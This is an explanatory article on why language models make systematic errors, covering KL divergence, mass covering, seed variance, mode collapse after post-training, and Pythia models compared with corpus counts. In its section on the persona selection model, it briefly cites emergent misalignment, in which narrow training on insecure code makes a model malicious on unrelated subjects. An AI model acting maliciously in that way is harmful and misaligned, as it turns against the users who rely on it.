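# Systematic errors in language models that come from learning biases, not from chance or character

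## Three explanations for a language model's mistakes

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. The ones behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a text, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. To generate text, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

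Language models with advanced mathematical skill have stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and many models will give a birthday for a person they have no information about. One familiar explanation for such mistakes is that the software happened to pick a bad token. Another is that the mistake is a sign of the model's character, such as carelessness, dishonesty or eagerness to please. A third, less familiar explanation comes from statistics. A learner with limited data, size and training makes errors in regular directions, and someone who understands the learner and its data can often predict those directions without assuming the model has any character.

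The three explanations call for different fixes. Asking the model again helps if the mistake came from chance, but rarely otherwise. If an assistant gets a fact wrong because its training text mentioned the fact only once, retraining it to be more honest does not address the cause.

### What a base model learns

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. They first train a network on an enormous body of text only to predict the next token, which produces a base model. A base model given a question may continue with an answer or with five more questions in the style of an exam paper, depending on which is more likely in that sort of text. In the second stage, called post-training, developers use example dialogues, human preferences or automatic rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

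The base model is the easier place to start, because its training has a precise goal. For each token in the training text, the model incurs a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a half costs 0.69, one in a thousand costs 6.9, and zero costs infinity. The average penalty is the cross-entropy. In the notation of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, lightly simplified, with *p* for the distribution of the data and *q* for the model's, it is

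L(q) = E[−log q(x)],

where E means the average over texts x drawn from *p*. Adding and subtracting log p(x) inside the average splits this in two:

L(q) = E[−log p(x)] + E[log (p(x)/q(x))] = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p) is the entropy of the data, the text's own unpredictability, which training does not change. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Lowering the cross-entropy therefore lowers the KL divergence by the same amount, and a perfect learner would copy the data's distribution exactly.

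A language model that matched its training data perfectly would still output falsehoods, because people write falsehoods and the model would reproduce them as often as they appear in the data. Most of the errors discussed here are different, because in them the model's output departs from the data.

The order of *p* and *q* matters too. If a model gives zero probability to a kind of sentence that makes up 1% of the data, its loss is infinite. If it instead matches the data perfectly except for putting 1% of its probability on gibberish, the extra loss is −log 0.99, or about 0.01. Training therefore penalizes leaving out real sentences far more than including gibberish, so a model that can't match the data exactly will tend to spread its probability too widely, which is known as mass covering.

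Every real model has to compromise. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, fitted the final losses of its training runs with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the remaining letters are constants estimated from the runs. Here E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which should match the entropy of the text. The term with N is the price of finite size. The term with D is the price of stopping after finitely many steps on a finite sample. Together those two prices estimate the KL divergence that is left over. More data cannot remove the first of them: as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) puts the point, a finite transformer (the standard network design) would fall short of the true distribution even with infinite data.

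The formula shows how large the shortfall is but not where in the language it lies, so two models with equal loss could be wrong about quite different things. Explaining a particular mistake requires finding something that would have predicted it.

### What would have predicted the error?

An error is random if nothing stable would have predicted which way the answer went wrong. Random errors change from one sample or training run to the next and average out over many of them.

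The direction of a structured error follows from how often an item occurs in the training corpus, how complex the underlying pattern is, and what the architecture can represent. Such errors come from inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favor some patterns over others that fit its data equally well. For example, the numbers 2, 4, 8 fit both "double each time" and "add 2, then 4, then 6". The learner's bias determines which rule it picks, and if the other rule is correct, anyone who knew the bias could have predicted the error.

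Trigram models are the clearest example of errors caused by architecture. These models, which were dominant in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the two words before it. Kalai and colleagues consider such a model completing the sentences "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". The right endings are "her mind" and "his mind". But the last two words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model must give both the same distribution for the next word. If the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. The two-word limit explains this error without assuming that the model has views about women.

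The third possible explanation is a persona, a character that the model simulates and whose traits shape its behaviour across unrelated subjects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on what sort of individual a language model might contain, uses "persona" only for a stable profile that can be recognised on different occasions, and accepts that many of the roles a model plays don't meet this standard. If the character is careless, the model should make mistakes in dates, citations and unit conversions alike, so mistakes in dates alone are little evidence of a careless character.

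These definitions distinguish errors by what predicts them, not by their ultimate cause. Training also produces personas, so tracing an error to training does not show whether it comes from a persona or a learning bias.

### One wrong birthday, read three ways

Adam Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. A slightly different model might consistently answer 1 January for people whose birthdays it never learned.

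The three DeepSeek answers look like chance because they differ. That randomness comes from sampling, in which the network stays the same and the software draws a different token each time. The imaginary model's answer does not vary, which seems to rule out sampling. But the probabilities are more informative than the repeated answer, because many systems always take the most probable token. If 1 January has a probability of 1% and every other date has slightly less than 0.3%, such a system will always answer 1 January, even though the underlying preference is slight.

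Chance can also enter during training. A network starts from random parameters and reads its training text in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. Asking one trained model the same question a thousand times averages out the sampling noise but not these effects of training, which can be large. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, changing only the seed. Test scores were similar across runs, apart from two in which the training loss had spiked, but runs of the same size got different questions wrong. Their answers agreed at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

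This also happens in larger models. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with different seeds, even when the data order was fixed and only the starting parameters varied.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the PolyPythias runs at each model size to find where they disagree. If models could fit the data perfectly, all runs would arrive at the same distribution. The researchers measured the KL divergence between runs and found that, for a period early in training, the runs grew less alike even as each got better at prediction. The larger models then slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Runs agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words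 such as "the", but on rare tokens they finished further apart than they began. This complicates the division between random and structured error, because one can predict where random error will occur (in rare material, such as the birthdays of obscure people) but not its direction.

The imaginary model's tendency to favor 1 January might be an accident of one training run, which could be tested by training it again with another seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model three times with the same recipe, changing only the seed. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change of data or method in the study. Yet all three models wrote their reasoning in Greek every time, and at nearly the same length, between 132 and 152 words. Three runs are few, but chance is an unlikely explanation for such consistent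 results.

Suppose the 1 January error survives as well. The structured explanation is then that the error comes from the corpus. People and databases often record 1 January when only the year of birth is known, and if the training text is full of such entries, a learner with no information about a particular person will lean toward that date. This explanation also predicts that the model's preferences among the other dates should roughly follow their frequencies in the corpus, and that the error should vanish for people whose birthdays appear often. Kalai and colleagues note that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong.

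A persona explanation would say that the model is simulating a bluffer, someone who would rather make up a date than admit ignorance. That predicts invention in other subjects too, which is common. For example, three popular chatbots gave three different wrong titles when asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation. But bluffing doesn't explain why the model answers 1 January and not 9 March. The two explanations are compatible, because bluffing affects whether the model answers at all and corpus frequency affects which answer it gives. A habit of guessing across many subjects also doesn't have to come from a character. Kalai and colleagues trace much of this guessing to benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know", which would encourage guessing about anything.

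### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the persona explanation. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published it on 23 February. The paper credits the idea to several earlier writers, two of whom wrote in 2022.

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Andreas argued that because people write with beliefs and goals, a good predictor of text has to infer what sort of person is writing. To show how this can happen, Andreas ran a toy experiment with an encyclopedia of 10,000 short documents generated by three kinds of author. Some believed one set of propositions, some believed a different set, and some believed everything in both, contradictions included. The documents weren't labeled by author type. A small network trained on them produced documents of the three kinds in nearly equal shares (31%,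 33% and 36%), and a simple classifier could recover the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set that state to the average for the first kind of author, the network produced that author's propositions 89% of the time. The network could write like one person within a document, but it had no coherent beliefs overall, since one document could contradict the next.

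"Simulators", an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes a model trained on prediction as a simulator. It treats characters with goals as things the simulator runs, distinct from the simulator in the way a simulated storm is distinct from the weather software.

*The Persona Selection Model* extends this picture to assistants in four claims. Pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas. Post-training updates that distribution, with each training example serving as evidence that shifts weight toward characters who would have given the rewarded answer and away from those who would have given a different one. The result is still a distribution, so context and chance still affect which version of the Assistant appears. Finally, asking what the Assistant, as the model represents that character, would do helps predict what an AI system will do. The best-known evidence is emergent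 misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault such as insecure code makes a model malicious on unrelated subjects.

This argument also involves inductive bias. Marks and colleagues think that deep learning tends to reuse machinery it already has, much as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones into many kinds of limb, and that post-training therefore adjusts an existing character instead of building something new. If they are right, the persona is itself a product of learning bias, though its traits may still be the best guide to what the system does next.

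Marks and colleagues collect awkward cases for their theory under the heading "Complicating evidence". Assistants have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" and given bizarre answers to altered versions of well-known riddles, which a knowledgeable person would be unlikely to do. Marks and colleagues compare such mistakes to a story in which a character states that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have known better and made the character wrong on purpose. The writer may also not have known better, or not have been able to write the character any better. A third possibility is that the line has some other purpose, such as passing readers a coded message through the digits. They argue that only the third explanation would count against the theory, and they attribute the odd mistakes of real assistants to the first two. In the "strawberry" case, the underlying model probably doesn't have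 the right count to give to its character.

Systematic error seems to be the correct explanation for mistakes about letters. Models receive text as tokens, so "DEEPSEEK" arrives as D/EEP/SEE/K, which Kalai and colleagues identify as one obstacle to counting its letters. The Assistant can be helpful and confident in a reply that contains a systematic spelling error.

Another case is harder to classify. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out privately that it does, replied that it does not, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong bias toward answering "No" to yes/no questions about basic arithmetic. They suggest that the model was trying to combine two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one who suspects a trick question and one who is knowledgeable. They may be right, but a learned surface pattern would produce just this kind of bias toward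 one word in one class of question, and their suggestion predicts nothing beyond what the bias already does.

If the author analogy lets every unhuman mistake count as a limit of the author, then such mistakes can hardly ever be evidence against the persona account, and they cannot be evidence for it either. Appealing to the author's limits is informative only when someone can specify, before looking at the output, which mistakes a learner with those limits should make.

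## Models trained on an artificial language with known probabilities

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so a language model's error in estimating it can't be measured exactly. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* by creating an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute.

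They trained GPT-2-medium, OpenAI's 2019 network of roughly 350 million parameters, on 1.5 million sentences from web pages. The trained network then defined the artificial language. A sentence's true probability in this language is the product of the probabilities the network gives each token in turn, and sampling the network produces new sentences. These sentences read like slightly faulty news copy. In one, a woman named Susan MacMahon has a husband named Elizabeth Bailey. Such errors don't matter for the experiment, because the models under test had to learn this language, not English.

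Those models were new GPT-2 networks of several sizes and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time. LeBrun and colleagues trained them on sentences from the language and then scored 500,000 fresh sentences twice, once under the language L and once under the trained model M. The error for a sentence x is

error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x).

A negative error means that the model underestimates the sentence. At −2.3, for example, the model gives it a tenth of its true probability.

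The task is easier than learning English. A GPT-2-medium learner has the same architecture and tokenizer as the model that generates the language, so some setting of its parameters would reproduce the language exactly. Any shortfall therefore comes from limited data or imperfect training.

### Where the probability went

In the first experiment, each model trained on 1 million sentences. The models underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the underestimate was larger for sentences that were rarer in the language. GPT-2-medium did only slightly better than GPT-2-small. By about the fifth pass through the data, its error had fallen to almost nothing on both common and rare training sentences, but the error remained on new sentences and was still larger for rare ones.

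In a second experiment, LeBrun and colleagues sampled 500,000 new sentences for each of 60 rounds of training, 30 million in all. Errors fell at first and then levelled off. The researchers conclude that more data reduces the underestimation but does not eliminate it.

The probabilities of all possible sequences add up to 1, so if a model gives real sentences too little, it must give other sequences too much. The models did not overestimate common sentences, so the researchers tested damaged ones. They randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or replaced tokens in the test sentences, up to 30 times each, which produced 15 million sequences. They scored these with the GPT-2-medium model trained on 30 million sentences. Its estimates for lightly damaged sentences were about right, but it increasingly overestimated the probability of sequences as the damage increased. It also overestimated strings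 of randomly chosen tokens.

Finally, the researchers compared languages with different temperatures. The temperature is a number that divides a network's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes the distribution sharper, and one above 1 makes it flatter. The main experiments used 0.85. When the researchers compared languages at 0.70, 0.85, 1.00 and 1.15, the models came closest to the true probabilities on the flatter ones. This fits their overall conclusion that language models spread probability too evenly over possible sequences.

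### Which of these results could have come out otherwise?

The headline result, that models underestimate, could not have. The test sentences come from the language itself, and the average error over such sentences is

E[log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)] = −KL(p_L‖p_M).

KL divergence is never negative, so any imperfect model underestimates the log probability of the language's sentences on average, even if its errors are due to chance. Suppose the language is a fair coin, and one training run gives heads a probability of 60% and another gives it 40%. The two runs average to the correct 50%, but the average error in log probability within each run is ½ log(0.6/0.5) + ½ log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.02. An imperfect model must also overestimate something. Only the pattern of errors, meaning which sentences get too little probability and which sequences get too much, can reveal a learning bias.

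The accumulation of small errors over long sentences doesn't fully explain why models make worse errors on rarer sentences. Long sentences are usually rare because each extra token multiplies a sentence's probability by a number below 1. Among the samples that LeBrun and colleagues print, the fragment "anticipating experience" has a log probability of −21.7, and the 26-word sentence about Susan MacMahon has −86.5. If a model made the same small error on every token, rare sentences would have larger total errors simply because they have more tokens. The researchers tested this by multiplying the average error per token by sentence length, and the actual errors on long sentences were larger than predicted. This test doesn't show how much of the pattern comes from rarity itself, which would require comparing common and rare sentences of the same length.

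Sentence length also complicates the temperature result, because the researchers compared the four languages at equal sentence probability. One sampled sentence from the sharpest language has 35 words and a log probability of −92.7, while one from the flattest has 13 words and a log probability of −90.6. Some of the advantage of flat languages may come from comparing short sentences with long ones.

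The plateau after 30 million sentences is weak evidence that models could never close the gap, because even steady progress would have looked flat by then. If error fell in proportion to D^−0.3, where D is the number of training sentences, the last of the 60 rounds would reduce it by only half a percent. The training schedule may also have contributed to the plateau. The researchers halved the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, whenever loss on a validation set rose, so a few chance increases could have slowed learning drastically.

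There is also direct evidence that lower error was possible. The GPT-2-medium trained on 30 million sentences reached an average perplexity of 21.6 on the artificial language. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so lower is better.) A GPT-2-medium already trained on ordinary web text reached 20.9 after fine-tuning on only 1 million sentences.

The perturbation test is the most informative of the four because it compares sequences that are equally rare in the language. At the same true probability, the model gives too little probability to sentences that the language produces and too much to heavily damaged ones. This wasn't mathematically guaranteed, since the excess could have gone entirely to fluent sentences that the language rarely produces. However, the test measures ratios, not totals. The model can give a garbled string a million times its true probability and still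 almost never produce it. Measuring the total probability that gibberish receives would require sampling sequences from the trained model and scoring them under the language.

Despite these reservations, the results are a good example of structured error. Two architectures and several network sizes erred in the same direction, and someone who knew how the models learned could have predicted that direction. A persona doesn't help explain the errors, because the models had no post-training and the errors are in the probabilities they assigned to isolated sentences.

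### Forward and reverse KL divergence

Mass covering is the likely reason the models give gibberish too much probability. It comes from minimizing the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q), which is an average over the data distribution p.

Suppose the data are an equal mixture of two bell curves, centered at −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and the learner is a single bell curve, which cannot match both. The forward KL divergence is lowest when the learner has the same mean and variance as the data. The mean is 0. The variance is 10, of which 1 comes from the width of each curve and 9 from the squared distance of its center from the mean. This wide curve has only 40% of the true density at the two peaks and about 28 times the true density at zero, where there is almost no data.

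Reversing the order gives KL(q‖p), the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the model's output. It penalizes a model for producing things that are rare in the data but barely penalizes it for leaving things out. By this measure, a narrow curve that covers only one of the two peaks is better than the wide one.

| | Wide curve (mean 0, variance 10) | Narrow curve (mean 3, variance 1) |
|---|---|---|
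| Forward KL(p‖q) | 0.46 | 8.3 |
| Reverse KL(q‖p) | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The wide curve is an example of mass covering, caused here by a learner too simple for its data. LeBrun's GPT-2-medium was not too simple, but limited training can have a similar effect. A model that has not yet learned which continuations are impossible does better by giving a little probability to each one it is unsure of than by ruling out one that then appears.

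This does not mean that a model trained on forward KL is always too spread out. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained 10,000 small GPT models on each of two artificial languages, in which the next token depends on the previous 16. Their measure is the collision probability C, the chance that two independent samples are the same token. It is the sum of the squared token probabilities, and a high value means a concentrated distribution. With b for the difference between the average trained model and the truth, the average gap at a given context splits exactly into three parts:

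E[C(q)] − C(p) = variance across runs + ‖b‖² + 2p·b.

The variance is random error, and it always makes models look too concentrated. In the coin example, the true collision probability is 0.50, but a model that puts 60% on one side, whether heads or tails, has a collision probability of 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. The last term can be negative. It outweighed the other two when models started from random parameters and had the least data, so those models were too spread out. At most larger sample sizes, the other two terms outweighed it, and the models were too concentrated.

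The two experiments are compatible. Collisions depend on squared probabilities, which are negligible for unlikely tokens, so they mostly reflect the most likely tokens, while LeBrun's log ratio is sensitive to errors in the tail. A model can be overconfident about its most likely tokens and still leave too much probability on thousands of bad ones. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the size of the collision gap is at most the square root of KL(p‖q), so the gap, whether positive or negative, must shrink toward zero as the model approaches the true distribution.

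### Patterns with exceptions

Kulikov, Welleck and Cho (2021), in *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling*, examined the most probable sequences instead of the rare ones. Their artificial languages have 7 tokens and a maximum length of 10, which gives about 12 million sequences, few enough to rank them all. They took the k most probable sequences of the true language and measured how far down the model's ranking one must go to find them all. If k is 200 and the model has the same top 200, the distance is 200. If the model ranks one of those sequences 50,000th, the distance is at least 50,000.

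Some of the languages were regular, with probabilities from a randomly initialized LSTM. Others had no pattern, because each sequence got its own random score. A third group combined the two, giving a regular pattern with arbitrary exceptions. LSTM models trained on samples from the regular languages sometimes ranked the most probable sequences better than the training sample did. On the languages with no pattern, the models memorized the sample and recovered nothing beyond it. They did worst on the combined languages, where they lost some of the k most probable sequences even when k was small.

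The success on regular languages is partly an artifact, since the language was defined by the same kind of network that learned it. The failure on mixed languages is more relevant to ordinary text, which also combines regular grammar with many arbitrary exceptions. It suggests that a model can misjudge even quite probable sequences if they don't follow the pattern of the rest.

### Removing the excess when generating text

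If a base model leaves too much probability on bad tokens, the software that samples from it can remove some. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, treat a model's next-token distribution as a mixture,

P_model = λ P_true + (1 − λ) Q,

where Q is nearly uniform over the vocabulary and λ is close to 1. They think that Q arises from hedging, as a model in training keeps meeting new text and cannot afford to rule much out.

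Even a small share for Q makes bad tokens likely in a long text. If 1% of the probability at each step goes to bad tokens, a 500-token text has less than a 1% chance of avoiding them all. One bad token also tends to lead to more, because it creates a context unlike anything in the training data. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a model that predicts each word from the previous four. Its ordinary output was locally coherent, but when they mixed in a uniform distribution, the text became nonsense after the first stray word.

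Truncation sampling sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero before each draw. The popular top-p method keeps the likeliest tokens until their total reaches a set level, such as 95%. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this can remove perfectly good words. After "Donald", GPT-2-large gives 96% to "Trump", so top-p discards everything else, including words with far more probability than Q could supply. Their alternative removes only tokens with probability below

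η = min(ε, √ε · exp(−h)),

where ε is a small constant, around 0.0009, and h is the entropy of the next-token distribution. When many words are plausible, h is large and the threshold drops. Human raters found long documents made this way more plausible than those from earlier methods.

Truncation corrects the excess probability that models give to bad tokens, but it doesn't raise the probability of rare good tokens that models underestimate. LeBrun's models already gave rare sentences too little probability, and truncation reduces the probability of some of them to zero.

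### Narrowing after post-training

Chatbots are more likely to repeat the same joke than to produce gibberish. This repetition is an example of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few typical outputs and loses the rest. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base version came fairly close to an even spread. The post-trained versions strongly favored 7, and Llama-Instruct, Meta's own assistant version, gave it most of the time. When asked for lists of ten random numbers, the post-trained versions usually avoided repeats. Truly random lists of that length most often contain three repeats, and so did the base version's lists.

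Models lose more often in games when their moves are predictable. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see their move probabilities. Out of every 100 rounds, the 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more than it won. For Llama-Instruct, the difference was 50.

The assistant might choose 7 because it simulates a person, and people also tend to choose 7 when asked for a random number. This persona explanation would have to account for why post-training enlarged the preference, since 7 was already the base models' most common answer, though by a much smaller margin.

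Post-training with reinforcement learning typically looks for a distribution π that earns a high reward r without moving far from the earlier model π_ref. It maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where y is an answer and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, observe, the distribution unavoidably collapses. With it, the optimum is π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

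Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings contain a bias toward typical text. They model the reward as the answer's true quality plus α log π_ref(y), which turns the optimum into

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When all answers are equally good, the optimum depends only on the base model's probabilities and the exponent γ. Suppose a base model gives 7 a probability of 15% and each of the other ten numbers 8.5%. With γ = 6, the optimum gives 7 about 75%. The calculation turns a slight preference into a strong one without referring to a character.

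To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* uses 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which human raters had given both answers the same correctness score. The raters tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to measure typicality. This is good evidence of a preference for typical text, but some of it may be deserved, since typical wording can be easier to follow. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer, so they don't give the value of γ in a real assistant.

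A model flexible enough to reach the target distribution π* would do so whether it minimized forward or reverse KL divergence, so the direction of the divergence doesn't explain why such a model concentrates on one peak, though it is a common explanation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that fine-tuning on example answers minimizes forward KL, which encourages a model to cover all the peaks of a distribution, while reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL, here the divergence from π to π*, which encourages it to concentrate on one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that in common settings, such as a weak penalty, the target itself is concentrated, whether the penalty uses forward or reverse KL.

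Fine-tuning on examples can also make a model's answers much less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studied Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage, and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the version built for long reasoning, fine-tuning on examples removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and the later stages changed little. In the general assistant version, fine-tuning removed 38%, and training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers removed another 23%. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average.

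The reasoning version's examples came from only two other models. Forward KL makes a learner cover its data, so narrow data produce a narrow model. The excess probability on gibberish therefore comes from pretraining, and most of the narrowing comes from whichever stage of post-training introduces uniform examples or a reward for typical answers. Some of the narrowing is desirable because wrong answers disappear too. On one set of programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the lost diversity was among correct solutions.

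Skobelev and colleagues tested four small post-trained models on programming problems. Two wrote more varied solutions than people had, and two wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on enough human solutions brought the variety of all four closer to the human level.

Researchers can sometimes identify the documents responsible. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's recurring stories about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A description of the habit as a simulated author's taste would not have predicted the name or the lighthouse.

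Models can often still produce the lost answers when prompted differently. Zhang and colleagues asked models for five responses with a probability for each, a method they call verbalized sampling, and diversity in creative writing rose to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its usual level. The improvement may not come from the stated probabilities, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers, without probabilities, worked about as well or better. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possible answers to a set of simple questions when asked this way and 87% when also asked for probabilities.

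## Pythia models compared with the text they were trained on

For real English, the nearest substitute for the true probabilities is a count of what follows each phrase in the training text. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, made these counts for Pythia, a family of base models from the research group EleutherAI. The models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 300 billion tokens of English, and those Izzo tested have 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

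Suppose a context x (the text before the next token) occurs count(x) times in the corpus, and token y follows it count(xy) times. The empirical next-token distribution gives y the probability

p_emp(y | x) = count(xy) / count(x).

A model with the lowest possible training loss would reproduce these fractions exactly. Izzo measured how far the real models fall from them with the total variation distance,

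TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common. If "tea" follows a phrase 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%, a model that gives them 60% and 40% is at a distance of 0.1.

Izzo drew a stratified sample of 83,963 contexts, spread as evenly as the corpus allowed across nine lengths, from 1 to 64 tokens, and seven frequency bands, from under ten occurrences to over a million. A random sample would have been nearly useless, because almost any string of 20 or more tokens occurs only once. The percentages therefore describe this sample and not ordinary text, in which long contexts that occur once are far more common.

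For 20% of the sampled contexts, the model's distribution was within a distance of 0.0056 of the corpus distribution, which is almost a perfect match. Agreement generally improved with model size and training, but a second group of contexts still had distances close to 1 at the end of training. One-token contexts mostly had moderate distances, while long contexts tended to have very small or very large ones.

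The tenth of contexts that the 12-billion-parameter model matched best occurred a median of about 22,000 times and almost always had a single continuation. Many were templates or fragments of code. The tenth it matched worst occurred a median of two times. In those contexts the model was usually unsure rather than confidently wrong, with a median entropy of 4.52, about the same as a choice among 92 equally likely tokens.

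### Contexts that occur once

The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the Pile, so the empirical distribution gives probability 1 to the token that came next. The distance between this distribution and the 12-billion-parameter model's is 1.00, to two decimal places. This is hardly a mistake by the model, since many words could follow the phrase.

Even a perfect model would score badly on this measure. If the true distribution is p, its average distance from a single observed continuation is 1 − Σp(y)², which is 0.9 when ten continuations are equally likely. Izzo therefore attributes most of the largest gaps to estimation error in the corpus counts. A model that matched these counts exactly would have memorized its training text and learned less about English.

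### Frequent contexts with many continuations

Small counts can't explain the poor fit on some very frequent contexts. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the 12-billion-parameter model's gap rose with the entropy of the corpus distribution. The rank correlation was +0.81, where 1 would mean that both measures put the contexts in the same order. For example, the Java fragment "@Expose private String", which comes before a variable name, occurs 14,151 times, but the model's distance from the corpus distribution is 0.79.

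Sampling noise is probably too small to explain that. The corpus distribution has an entropy of 5.74, equivalent to about 310 equally likely continuations. With that many equally likely continuations, a distribution estimated from 14,151 independent draws would typically be about 0.06 from the true one. Rare continuations and copied source files would raise that distance, but probably not to 0.79.

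The model's entropy for this fragment is 6.91, equivalent to about 1,000 equally likely tokens. In all four frequent contexts that Izzo prints, the model's distribution is flatter than the corpus's. This resembles the excess spread that LeBrun and colleagues found, but four examples picked for their large gaps are weak evidence of a general rule. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models? (2024)* provides better evidence from artificial languages, where the true probabilities are known. Transformers did worse than count-based methods when the next-symbol probabilities were arbitrary.

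A more mundane explanation for part of the gap is that Pythia rarely saw the phrase without other text before it. Training splits the Pile into windows of 2,048 tokens, and a phrase has nothing before it only when it starts a window. A phrase that occurs 14,151 times does so about seven times. In all other cases, the model predicts the variable name from both the phrase and the code above it, and the loss never directly trains it to match the average over all possible preceding code.

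Two of Izzo's results fit this explanation. The models matched counts from the start of windows no better than counts from the middle, so those few direct examples seem to have had little influence. Among frequent, high-entropy contexts, longer ones had smaller gaps (a rank correlation of −0.70), as expected if the missing text were the problem. Izzo suggests instead that the gaps are smaller because longer inputs let a transformer express more distributions, though Izzo's low-rank test gives little reason to blame the output layer alone.

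### Is the gap the same in every training run?

Izzo uses PolyPythias, the set of Pythia models retrained with other seeds, to estimate how much of the gap comes from chance. For each size, Izzo takes one fully trained run as a fixed reference, measures how far another run's predictions are from it on the sampled contexts, and compares that distance with the distance between the model and the corpus.

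The average distance between runs is larger than the average distance from the corpus in the 70-million-parameter model, but smaller in the two larger models. Even those two are relatively small, since van der Wal and colleagues retrained no model above 410 million parameters. Izzo interprets the pattern to mean that each model size tends toward a typical distribution, with training noise that matters less as size grows.

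A little algebra shows what the comparison can establish. Let a run's error on one token's probability be b + e, where b is the same in every run and e is random with mean zero and variance v. The average squared distance from the target is b² + v, and the average squared distance between two independent runs is 2v. If errors were pure chance, two runs would therefore be farther from each other than from the target, by a factor of about 1.4 in ordinary distance. A shared bias can be present even in the 70-million-parameter model. In the larger ones, b² must exceed v, so most of the departure is shared. (This is only a rough guide, because total variation adds absolute differences and not squares.)

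So chance is a poor explanation for most of the larger models' gap. But b measures departure from the corpus counts, and in rare contexts that departure may be sound generalization. Contexts that occur fewer than ten times make up 17% of the sample and could add as much as 0.17 to the average distance. For example, only one word follows "serious challenges, like" in the Pile, but two good runs will both spread probability over the many words that could follow it. As models improve, the runs get closer to each other but not to that arbitrary word. The shift Izzo observed would therefore appear even if the models were converging on the true probabilities of English. Repeating the comparison on contexts that occur thousands of times would test for bias much better.

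The counts may also come from slightly different text than some of the models were trained on. PolyPythias used the standard Pile, while Izzo's printed examples come from "Pythia-12B-deduped", part of a second series that EleutherAI trained on a version without duplicates. Using the same counts for both would create a gap between counts and model in every run of one group, and that gap would have nothing to do with learning.

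A separate problem affects the trend with model size. EleutherAI initialized the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models incorrectly, which may have made their training less effective. The average gap does not shrink steadily up to the largest model, though Izzo traces the irregularity entirely to one-token contexts. The comparison between runs does not use the 6.9- or 12-billion-parameter model.

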